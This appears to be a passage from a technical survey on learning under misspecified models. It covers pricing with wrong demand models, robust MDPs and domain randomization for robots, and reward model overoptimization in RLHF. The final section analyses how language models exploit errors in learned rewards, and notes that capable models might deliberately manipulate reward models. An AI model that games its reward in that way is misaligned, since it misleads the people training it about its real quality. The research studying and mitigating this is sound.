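If the seller starts with even odds and charges 6, it sells 3 units on average, compared with an average prediction of 4. If it sells exactly 3, the probability of the optimistic model falls from 50% to 1.8%, and the seller almost certainly charges 4 next. If it then sells 7 units, compared with an average prediction of 6, the probability returns to 50%. Because the average changes at the two prices are equal and opposite, the seller charges each price half the time in the long run. It earns 23 per round on average, but would earn 28 if it always charged 4.

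On the last two demand curves, the optimistic model fits better at both prices, so the seller becomes certain of it and always charges 6. That is the better price for the third curve but the worse one for the fourth. Dai and colleagues list the regret in this case, uniform dominance, as zero, but it is zero only if the better-fitting model also recommends the better price.

The possible outcomes depend on how the seller misjudges price sensitivity. Both models assume that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by 1. If the true reduction is smaller, the seller may settle permanently on the wrong price but can't keep switching between prices forever. If the true reduction is larger, sales are lower than expected at a high price and higher than expected at a low one, which can keep the seller switching. Dai and colleagues prove this for any two models with the same wrong slope.

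Economists call the stable outcomes Berk-Nash equilibria, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014; published in *Econometrica* in 2016). In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs favour the models closest to the data that action produces. The closest models are those with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For normally distributed sales with the same variance, the closest model is the one with the smallest squared prediction error. Both outcomes for the first demand curve are Berk-Nash equilibria, although one permanently reduces revenue.

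In the self-defeating case, the seller's beliefs never settle at such a point, but the share of time they fall in any given range approaches a fixed number. Dai and colleagues can therefore predict how often the seller will charge each price, even though the price never settles.

A richer set of models can end the cycle without leading to the best price. Suppose true demand is 15 − 2p, as in the second row, and the seller considers every demand curve of the form α − p instead of only two. If it always charges the best price under its best-fitting model, it settles on 5, earns 25 per round, and sees its model predict sales correctly at that price. If it also estimates the slope, and varies its price enough to do so, it finds the true best price, 3.75, and earns 28.1 per round.

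Dai and colleagues also study larger finite sets of models. Under a mild symmetry condition, the more models there are, the harder it is for all of them to remain plausible, so they expect the seller's beliefs to concentrate on one model or a small group. Dai (2025), in an earlier paper also titled *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, simulated a learner that assumed a smooth, single-peaked reward curve when the true curve had a dip around its peak. The most probable parameters never settled, and the learner kept losing a roughly constant amount per round.

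### When concern about the model rises and falls

The sellers described so far never consider that all their models may be wrong. Giacomo Lanzani studied agents who do consider this, and who worry more about it when their models fit the data poorly. *Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) describes these agents and explains how their concern can cause a different kind of cycle.

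Like the infra-Bayesian learner described earlier, such an agent judges an action by a bad case. It imagines that an adversary replaces the model's distribution of outcomes with a worse one, but the adversary pays a price for moving away from the model. For each model, the value of an action is the lowest possible total of

expected payoff + (divergence from the model)/λ,

where λ measures the agent's concern. If it considers several models, it averages these values using their current probabilities. When λ is close to zero, the agent trusts its models and uses ordinary expected payoffs. When λ is very large, departures from the models cost the adversary almost nothing, and the agent prepares for the worst.

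In an example from the paper, the agent's only model says that a risky action yields 1 with a probability of 70% and otherwise nothing. A safe action always yields 0.4. With a λ of 1, the agent acts as if the risky action succeeded only 46% of the time. Including the adversary's penalty, the risky action has a value of 0.58, so the agent still prefers it. If λ exceeds about 2.6, the value falls below 0.4 and the agent switches to the safe action.

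Cycles occur because λ depends on how well the model has fitted recent data. Fudenberg and Mudekereza give the example of a central bank choosing between a fixed exchange rate, which is safe, and a managed float, which works better if the bank's model is reliable. When the model fails to predict a shock under the float, the bank becomes more concerned about its model and fixes the exchange rate. During the calm that follows, outcomes match the model better, so the bank's concern fades and it returns to the float, and these repeated changes damage its credibility.

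Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that a preference for simple worst-case scenarios can remove these cycles. They add μ times the entropy of the adversary's distribution to the total above, where entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. When μ is positive, more concentrated scenarios receive a smaller penalty. The penalty applies only to the scenarios that the agent fears, so unlike the model selection methods in the previous section, it doesn't restrict which models the agent considers.

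This makes risky actions less attractive compared with safe ones. The adversary can make the risky action look worse by concentrating probability on failure, but it gains nothing by doing this to the safe action, whose payoff is the same whatever happens. In the example, with a λ of 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.4 lowers the imagined success rate from 46% to 44%. The effect on the choice is small, since the risky action's lead over the safe one shrinks only from 0.184 to 0.182. But if μ is large enough, the agent can no longer mix the two actions in the long run and settles on one of them.

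Fudenberg and Mudekereza show that this stability can increase long-run payoffs, as it might for a central bank that loses credibility each time it changes policy. But the preference for simplicity tends to favour safe actions, even when the risky one is better. If the model in the example is correct, an agent that settles on the safe action loses 0.3 per round.

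## A robot policy trained in simulation

Unlike a seller, who sees real sales even with a wrong demand model, many robots learn without any real data, because trial and error on hardware is slow and can cause damage. The designer trains a policy in a simulator and then copies it to the robot, so errors in the simulator may appear only after training ends. A single simulator is the narrowest possible model class because it contains only one environment. Designers can widen the class to include many possible environments, then either plan for the worst one or train on a random selection.

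### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a task with states is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. The learner maximizes expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value.

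A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy with the Bellman equation. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward of action a in state s, and V(s) the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from s. Then

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Value iteration starts with a guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 44 passes reduce it to less than 1% of its original size when γ is 0.9.

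### Exploited errors and compounding errors

Training in a simulator favours policies whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 100 policies would each succeed half the time on the robot, and the simulator's estimate of each success rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The policy that looks best will have a predicted success rate of about 75%, but it will still succeed only half the time. Real training searches through far more than 100 policies. The review *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* mentions agents that gained an unexpected advantage by exploiting a physics engine. A language model can exploit errors in a learned reward in a similar way.

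Small errors also compound over time. After one unexpected slip, the robot may be in a position it never encountered in training, and its next action may make things worse. To see how large the effect can be, suppose the simulator's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε. A simulated run and a real run then diverge with a probability of at most ε per step, so they have diverged by step t with a probability of at most tε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's estimate of a policy's total reward is wrong by at most

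ε(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = εγ / (1 − γ)².

With a γ of 0.99 and an ε of 0.001, the limit is 9.9, when the highest possible total is 100. If each error affected only the reward of its own step, the limit would be 0.1. Lattimore and colleagues found the same factor, 1/(1 − γ)², for planning with a linear model.

### Planning for the worst transition

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a set U of possible ones. The planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return:

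max over policies π of min over P in U of (expected return of π under P).

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) compare this to a game in which an adversary, called nature, chooses the worst plausible transition probabilities. Nature resembles the opponent in an adversarial bandit, but it controls transitions instead of rewards, and its choices must lie in U.

The problem becomes much easier under an assumption called rectangularity, which lets nature choose separately for every state and action. Each pair then has its own set U(s, a), and nature's choice for one pair does not restrict its choice for another. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs carry over in this case, and Nilim and El Ghaoui also studied rectangular sets in 2005. The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

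V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)].

Value iteration works as before, except that each pass also has to find nature's worst choice for every state and action.

If U contains the true transition probabilities, the robust policy is guaranteed to achieve at least its calculated worst-case return. A designer might estimate the probabilities from data and make U large enough to contain the true ones with a probability of 95%. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 95%, and proving this is an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes.

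### How rectangularity exaggerates the danger

The guarantee can be far too low when a single unknown quantity affects many states. Suppose a robot has to complete ten steps in a row to earn a reward of 1. In five of them it grips an object, and in the other five it slides the object across a table. The friction f is constant during the run, but the designer knows only that it lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Gripping is easier when friction is high and succeeds with probability f, while sliding succeeds with probability 1.7 − f. Without discounting, the value of the run is

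[f(1.7 − f)]⁵.

A change in friction helps one kind of step and hurts the other, so the value hardly depends on f. It is 0.72⁵, or about 0.193, at both ends of the range and 0.197 in the middle.

A rectangular planner works backwards from the last step. If the last step is a sliding step, the worst friction is 0.9, which gives a success probability of 0.8. The step before it is a gripping step, for which the worst friction is 0.8, and this also gives a success probability of 0.8. The value of the last two steps is therefore 0.64, and the value of all ten is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. If the two kinds of step alternate, this calculation assumes that the friction changes nine times during the run.

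Now suppose the robot can choose a safe option worth 0.15 instead.

| Option | Value at f = 0.80 | Value at f = 0.85 | Value at f = 0.90 | Rectangular worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step run | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.107 |
| Safe option | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The planner chooses the safe option and gives up more than a fifth of the reward, although the run is better at every possible friction. The exaggeration grows with the length of the task. For a 40-step task, the true worst case is more than ten times the rectangular one.

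*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) also objects that rectangular sets are conservative because they allow no relation between transitions from different states. Such sets would be appropriate if the friction could change at every step, as on a floor with wet patches.

### Linking the uncertainty across states

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but allows links between the actions available there. For example, suppose one of two doors leads to a reward and the other to nothing, and the robot doesn't know which is which. If nature could choose separately for each door, it would put nothing behind either. Because the doors are linked, a robot that chooses by tossing a coin finds the reward half the time. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to compute optimal policies for s-rectangular sets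 efficiently, though these policies may have to randomize, as in the example.

This doesn't help in the friction example, because gripping and sliding happen in different states. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is strongly NP-hard if U can link different states in any way, so probably no algorithm can solve all large problems of this kind in a reasonable time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem is still strongly NP-hard even if U is convex.

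Even calculating the worst case for a fixed policy can be just as hard. In a proof that Grand-Clément adapts from earlier work, the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in its starting state. Nature chooses where each move leads, using only permitted connections, and the probabilities of moving into each state must add up to 1. To make rewards as rare as possible, nature would send the robot through every other state once before it comes back to the start. With n states, the total discounted reward would then be 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is achievable only if the permitted connections allow such a round trip. Calculating the worst case would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a famous hard problem in computer science, by showing whether the trip exists.

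Links between states also make the ordinary Bellman approach fail, because the best action in a state can depend on where the robot might have started. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one unknown number affects two states. A robot that is certain to start in the second state should always take the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take that action only half the time. The worst case must use the same number in both states, and the number that is worst for one is best for the other.

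If friction is the only unknown number, the designer can calculate a policy's value at, say, 101 levels of friction and take the lowest result. But with 17 unknown numbers that each have ten possible values, the designer would need 10¹⁷ calculations per policy.

Some restricted links are easier to handle. Grand-Clément's notes cover a model called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how often transitions can deviate from their expected values. If every step in the friction example normally succeeds with probability 0.85 and at most four can drop to 0.8, the worst case is 0.154, and the planner correctly accepts the run. The planner only has to track how many deviations remain, which makes the problem five times as large. But the designer has to guess the limit. If the limit is five, the worst case is 0.145 and the planner refuses. The model also describes friction poorly, since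 a change in friction affects all ten steps.

Other models assume that all transitions depend on a few underlying factors. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines when a Bellman-type equation can solve models with links between states. It concludes that whenever it can, a designer can construct an equivalent rectangular set.

A robot can also reduce the damage by remembering what has happened. Suppose the robot in the two-door example returns to the doors after every visit, and the reward always stays behind the same door. With a γ of 0.9, a robot that tosses a coin each time has an expected return of 2.37. If it tosses a coin only for the first visit and then uses what it saw to choose the door with the reward, its expected return is 4.29. The second robot does better with the same set U because it finds out which environment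 it is in.

### Training on many simulators

Domain randomization replaces the worst case with an average. The designer chooses a probability distribution over the simulator's parameters ξ, such as mass, friction and the delay before a motor responds. Training then repeats three steps:

1. It draws a value for each parameter.
2. It runs the policy in a simulator with those values.
3. It adjusts the policy to increase its average return over many such runs.

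*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, defines the objective as maximizing the average over ξ of J(π, ξ), the expected return of policy π in the simulator with parameters ξ. It advises redrawing each parameter on the timescale at which it really varies. In the friction example, this means drawing f once per run. The average value of the run is then 0.196, so a policy trained this way would choose the run over the safe option. This approach avoids solving a hard minimization problem, but it doesn't guarantee the policy's performance at any particular friction.

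The method became established in the late 2010s. In an experiment published in 2018, a robot arm learned to push an object in simulations with randomized dynamics, then pushed the real object about as well. Randomization can make an even bigger difference for cameras. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained at OpenAI on computer-generated images to estimate a cube's position and orientation. With randomized lighting, materials and camera angles, its average error in orientation was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images. Without randomization, the error was only 4.0° in simulation but 129° on real images.

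Many designers still set the ranges by hand. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains robots to move around and handle objects in kitchens, samples static friction between 0.7 and 1.0. *SwingBot* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to swing from its arms, uses a range of 0.4 to 2.2 for the material of its hooks and sticks.

A range that is too wide can cause a policy to fail even if it contains the true value. Suppose a robot has to push a block with a strength within 10% of the correct strength, which is proportional to the friction. If the designer samples the friction uniformly between 0.8 and 0.9, a push suited to 0.85 always works. If the range is 0.4 to 1.2, no single strength works for more than about 27% of the range. The best choice on average is a push suited to 1.08, which works for frictions from 0.98 to 1.2. This policy always fails on a real table with a friction of 0.85, where a policy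 trained on the narrow range would have succeeded. If the robot also had a safe alternative worth half as much as a successful push, the policy trained on the wide range would never push.

A policy with memory could first give the block a gentle push and measure how far it moves. Akkaya and colleagues found this kind of adaptation in a robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube. The hand's neural network had a memory but received no direct information about the simulator's parameters. In simulation, flipping the cube took about 5.6 seconds at first and about 4 seconds later in the run. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the time went up again. They could also tell from the memory whether a cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

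### Widening the range during training

Memory helps only if training succeeds, and training on a very wide range from the start can be extremely slow. Akkaya and colleagues therefore developed automatic domain randomization, or ADR. It begins with a single simulator that matches measurements of the real robot and then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one parameter and sets it to the top or bottom of its current range, while drawing the others at random.
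2. It runs the policy and records how well it does.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it moves the end outwards if average performance is above an upper threshold and inwards if performance is below a lower one.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the hand had to turn a block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. In the second, it had to make a sequence of 43 moves on a Rubik's cube, equivalent to solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. A standard program worked out the moves, so the hand only had to perform them. The table shows the average number of successes in ten trials on the real hand.

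| Training | Block, simulated | Block, real | Cube, real | Full cube sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 2 of 10 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but the ADR policy had about five times as many successes on the real block. A designer who compared them only in simulation under the hand-set ranges would have chosen the wrong one. Hand-set ranges can also become outdated. An older policy from the same group averaged 18.8 successes in its original tests, but only 4.0 when the researchers retested it after changing the hardware and the simulation.

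Most of the improvement on the cube came from longer training on more computers. The cube work used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total. The two complete sequences also depended on sensors inside the cube. With cameras alone, the best policy completed no sequences in ten trials.

Another experiment tested the effect of widening the range gradually, separately from the effect of the final range. The researchers trained new policies with the range fixed at one of four widths that ADR had reached. Training took longer with wider ranges, and all of these policies improved more slowly than the one trained with a growing range. Training on a wide range from the start can be slow because a policy that almost never succeeds gets little information about how to improve.

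ADR uses many of its runs to test the ends of ranges. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, proposed a method called DORAEMON that uses ordinary training runs instead. It looks for the distribution with the highest entropy, and so the widest spread, that satisfies

probability of success ≥ α.

After each batch of runs, DORAEMON estimates how often the current policy would succeed under a slightly different distribution by reweighting the results it already has. A run counts double if its parameters are twice as likely under the new distribution. DORAEMON then widens the distribution as much as it can while meeting the success requirement and a limit on the size of each change. If success falls below α, it shifts the distribution back towards easier simulators.

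The designer has to define success and choose α instead of tuning the ranges. Tiboni and colleagues used an α of 0.5 because some simulators may be impossible to master. Their example is a cart that has to hold its position on a slope. If its motor can produce a force of only half the cart's weight, no policy can succeed on slopes steeper than 30°. Requiring success nearly every time would stop the distribution from growing near 30°, while an α of 0.5 lets it extend further. In their tests, policies trained with either requirement learned to handle all the feasible slopes.

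Tiboni and colleagues also tested five training methods on a real robot arm. The arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target, and the simulator had 17 uncertain parameters. One competing method, LSDR, adjusts the training distribution to improve performance over a wide range that the designer supplies.

| Training | Success in simulation, widest range | Success on the real robot, 30 attempts | Average distance from target, real robot |
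|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed wide range | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| ADR | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

The fixed wide range did worse than no randomization. All ten policies trained on it failed to learn any useful behaviour, so the problem was not just excessive caution. DORAEMON had 18 successes compared with 4 for the single simulator, which is a large advantage. Its lead over LSDR is only four successes and could be due to chance. Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's low result to slow growth of the range. OpenAI trained for much longer, so this result does not contradict its findings.

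A wider range can still reduce performance under DORAEMON. In two of six simulated tasks, policies got worse late in training, probably because they were trained in simulators that were too hard, and Tiboni and colleagues kept the best earlier version. For a hopping robot, they defined success as a return of at least 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. As the range kept growing, the typical return fell about as far as each threshold allowed. A designer who sets the threshold too low therefore gets a policy that works in many simulators but performs worse than it could in the real world.

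### Errors outside every range

Automatic methods are now widely available. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robot learning, includes a version of ADR. But *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that ADR adapts only the parameters the designer chose to randomize. If the real robot's joints have some play but the simulated joints have none, no range of masses or frictions will make the simulation match the robot. OpenAI's team tried to cover such gaps by adding disturbances from random neural networks. Their robot hand could still turn the cube several times while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together, though it had never trained under those conditions. The team did not measure how much performance dropped.

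Real data can correct simulator errors that randomization didn't cover. SimOpt uses runs on the real robot to adjust the distribution of simulators. Co-training mixes simulated data with recordings of people or robots performing the task in the real world. The survey reports that co-training raised the average success rate from 45% to 83% on six real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. The first survey describes what appears to be the same study, by Maddukuri and colleagues (2025), and adds that simulated data still helped when the real dataset grew to 400 demonstrations.

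## A language model trained against a learned reward

People can't rate every response that a language model produces during training, so developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. The language model then learns from these predictions and can learn to exploit errors in them, just as a robot trained in simulation can learn to exploit errors in the simulator.

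### From human comparisons to a reward

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat it as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. It has three steps:

1. The starting model writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one.
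2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. They usually assume that a person prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the true reward. A lead of 1 in reward then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison.
3. They train the language model to maximize its average predicted reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's responses. If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

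The narrow assumption is that the predicted reward stays accurate for responses unlike those that people compared. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison. The reward model may wrongly predict that an extremely long answer is better still. This can happen even if the class of reward models contains the true reward, because comparisons of ordinary answers provide little information about unusual ones.

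### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many tests they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

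They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and later fell as optimization against the predicted reward continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

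reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 and b is 0.1 in the first formula. The gold reward is highest at d = 5, where the gain is 2.5. At d = 10 the gain is zero, and beyond that the model is worse than at the start. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5, or 25 nats, would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. The largest test used 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. Gao and his co-authors had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, so this test checked its predictions beyond the data used to choose it.

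For any positive a and b, the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence for the same gain, so a limit on divergence that suits one method may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mainly because optimization leads to responses outside the reward model's training data. Random noise alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the predicted reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward would keep rising, on average by half as much as the predicted reward.

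Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The formula for reinforcement learning comes from runs without the penalty.

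Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the second formula implies that k rounds add b d log k to the gold reward. With b = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 0.7. Gao and his co-authors calculated this benefit but did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

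The shape of the curve therefore seems to hold beyond the original experiment, but the 2022 values of a and b cannot be relied on for current models. The gold model leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may fail for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### What a strong penalty gives up

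A strong enough KL penalty prevents over-optimization, but it also prevents improvement. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(predicted reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward model gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and all others 0.

| Penalty strength β | Probability of the correct answer |
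|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 11% |

With β = 1, the language model still gets the answer wrong 77% of the time, even though the reward model is perfect. If the reward model had instead mistakenly given the reward of 1 to a wrong answer with the same starting probability, the same table would show how often the language model gives that wrong answer. The penalty is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities, not on how reliable the predicted reward is.

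### When a few errors are enormous

The KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the predicted reward as the true reward plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, the predicted reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero.

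The proof uses a new language model that produces extreme errors slightly more often than the starting model. Suppose the starting model's errors have a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x². The new model produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average predicted reward by at least 10. Larger errors can be rarer and still raise the average by as much. The table compares this with a light tail, where errors exceed x with probability exp(−x).

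| Extreme responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, errors above 1,000 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100,000, errors above 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence is nearly zero, so the penalty is negligible whatever β is. The language model gives an ordinary response 99,999 times out of 100,000, and if the true reward has a light tail, its average is about the same as at the start. With the light tail, the same gain always requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and his co-authors also prove that, for light tails, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the error is independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit.

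In tests, two open reward models mostly appeared to have light-tailed scores. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but its scores for random text were harder to classify. The best result from a search for text with extremely high scores would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 if used in 1% of responses, at a divergence of about 13 nats.

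Training also might not find the harmful policies even if they exist, and they can't exist if the reward has an upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so their positive result may not apply either. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Caution that depends on the evidence

A more selective approach is to be cautious only where the data provide little information about the reward. The simplest version, called pessimism, scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data.

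Suppose the starting model gives a standard answer, which has a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers, A and B, once in 2,000 responses. Answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and all the remaining answers have a true reward of 0. The designer knows that one of the rare answers is excellent and the other is worthless, but not which is which. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in 1,000 comparisons. If neither appears, a reward model that favours B fits the data as well as one that favours A.

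A reward ensemble is a practical way to detect such gaps. Developers train several reward models, for example with different random starting values, and use the lowest of their predictions or subtract a penalty when they disagree. If some models score A higher and others score B higher, the lowest prediction for each is 0, and the language model keeps to the standard answer. It misses the extra 0.5 that A would have earned, but without more data, choosing between A and B would have been a guess. An ensemble works only if its models disagree. If they all happen to score B higher, or have all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are always better, the lowest prediction will also be wrong.

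Huang and colleagues achieve a similar effect with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Let C be the average, over the new model's responses, of each response's new probability divided by its starting probability. The chi-squared penalty is βC/2, apart from a constant. This penalty averages the ratio itself, whereas the KL penalty averages its logarithm. If a language model switches entirely to an answer that had a probability of 1 in 10,000, its KL divergence is 9.2, but C is 10,000.

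C is useful because it limits how much the reward model's errors can matter. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward on the starting model's responses. The average error on the new model's responses is the starting model's average of (probability ratio × error). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(average squared ratio × average squared error) = ε√C.

With an ε of 0.01, the new model's average error is at most 0.1 if C is 100, but it could reach 1 if C is 10,000. A penalty on C therefore discourages the changes that could make the prediction unreliable. The penalty also limits how much more likely any response can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, a response can become up to 22,026 times as likely under the KL penalty, but at most 11 times as likely under the chi-squared penalty.

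In the example with two rare answers, suppose the reward model wrongly favours B and β is 0.032. With the KL penalty, the language model gives the worthless answer B more than 99.9% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty, it gives B less than 1% of the time and the standard answer about 99%. A KL penalty with a β of about 0.14 would also work fairly well here, losing about 0.03 compared with the standard answer. But Huang and her co-authors construct a harder problem in which no β makes the KL penalty work well.

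Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that after n comparisons, its regret against any policy is at most of order √(C/n), where C is the value for that policy. This bound omits the size of the model class and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. In the example, C is 2 for always giving the standard answer, so √(C/n) is 0.045. For always giving A, C is 2,000, and the guarantee is useless. χPO is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any good policy that the data cover, but the guarantee does not extend to policies they cover poorly. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the highest C of any policy in the class, even if the data cover the best policy well.

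To get this rate, the designer has to choose β using the C of the policy to be matched, but that C is usually unknown. A β chosen without knowing C still gives regret of order C/√n. The theorem also assumes that the class of language models contains the best policy under the penalty, so its guarantee covers gaps in the data but not a class that is too narrow.

### Choosing among many responses

A later result covers reward errors of any origin. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) take the reward model as given and assume only that its root-mean-square error on the starting model's responses is ε. They study how to choose among many candidate responses to each prompt after training.

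Best-of-n sampling can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the starting model. C is therefore at most n, and errors in the predicted reward can cost about ε√n. With too few candidates, however, there may be no good response to choose. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret against a policy with coverage C is at most of order

C/n + ε√n,

apart from logarithms. The table uses an ε of 0.01 and a C of 10.

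| Candidates n | Too few good candidates | Errors in predicted reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More computation can thus make the guarantee worse, and the best n depends on C and ε, which the developer may not know. Huang and her co-authors prove that regret does grow with √n in the worst case. They also prove that no choice of n can guarantee regret below the order of ε^(2/3), which is 0.046 here.

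Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty without any further training:

1. It draws n responses and calculates a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, predicted reward − λ) equals β.
2. It draws new responses one at a time and rejects any with a predicted reward below λ.
3. It accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to its lead over λ, and returns the first one it accepts.

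For example, if four responses have predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4. If 1 is the highest possible reward, the algorithm always accepts a new response with a predicted reward of 1, and accepts one with 0.6 a third of the time. With this cutoff, no response becomes more than three times as likely as it was under the starting model, even if the algorithm can draw a million candidates. Best-of-n with a million candidates would almost certainly return a response with the highest score, even if such responses were rare and the score was misleading.

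With the best β, the regret is at most of order ε√C, or 0.03 in the example, and no algorithm can guarantee a better order. Reaching this bound takes roughly √C/ε candidates, or about 300, and drawing more doesn't weaken the guarantee. The developer still has to choose β, and the best value again depends on C and ε. If β is too high, the algorithm stays too close to the starting model.

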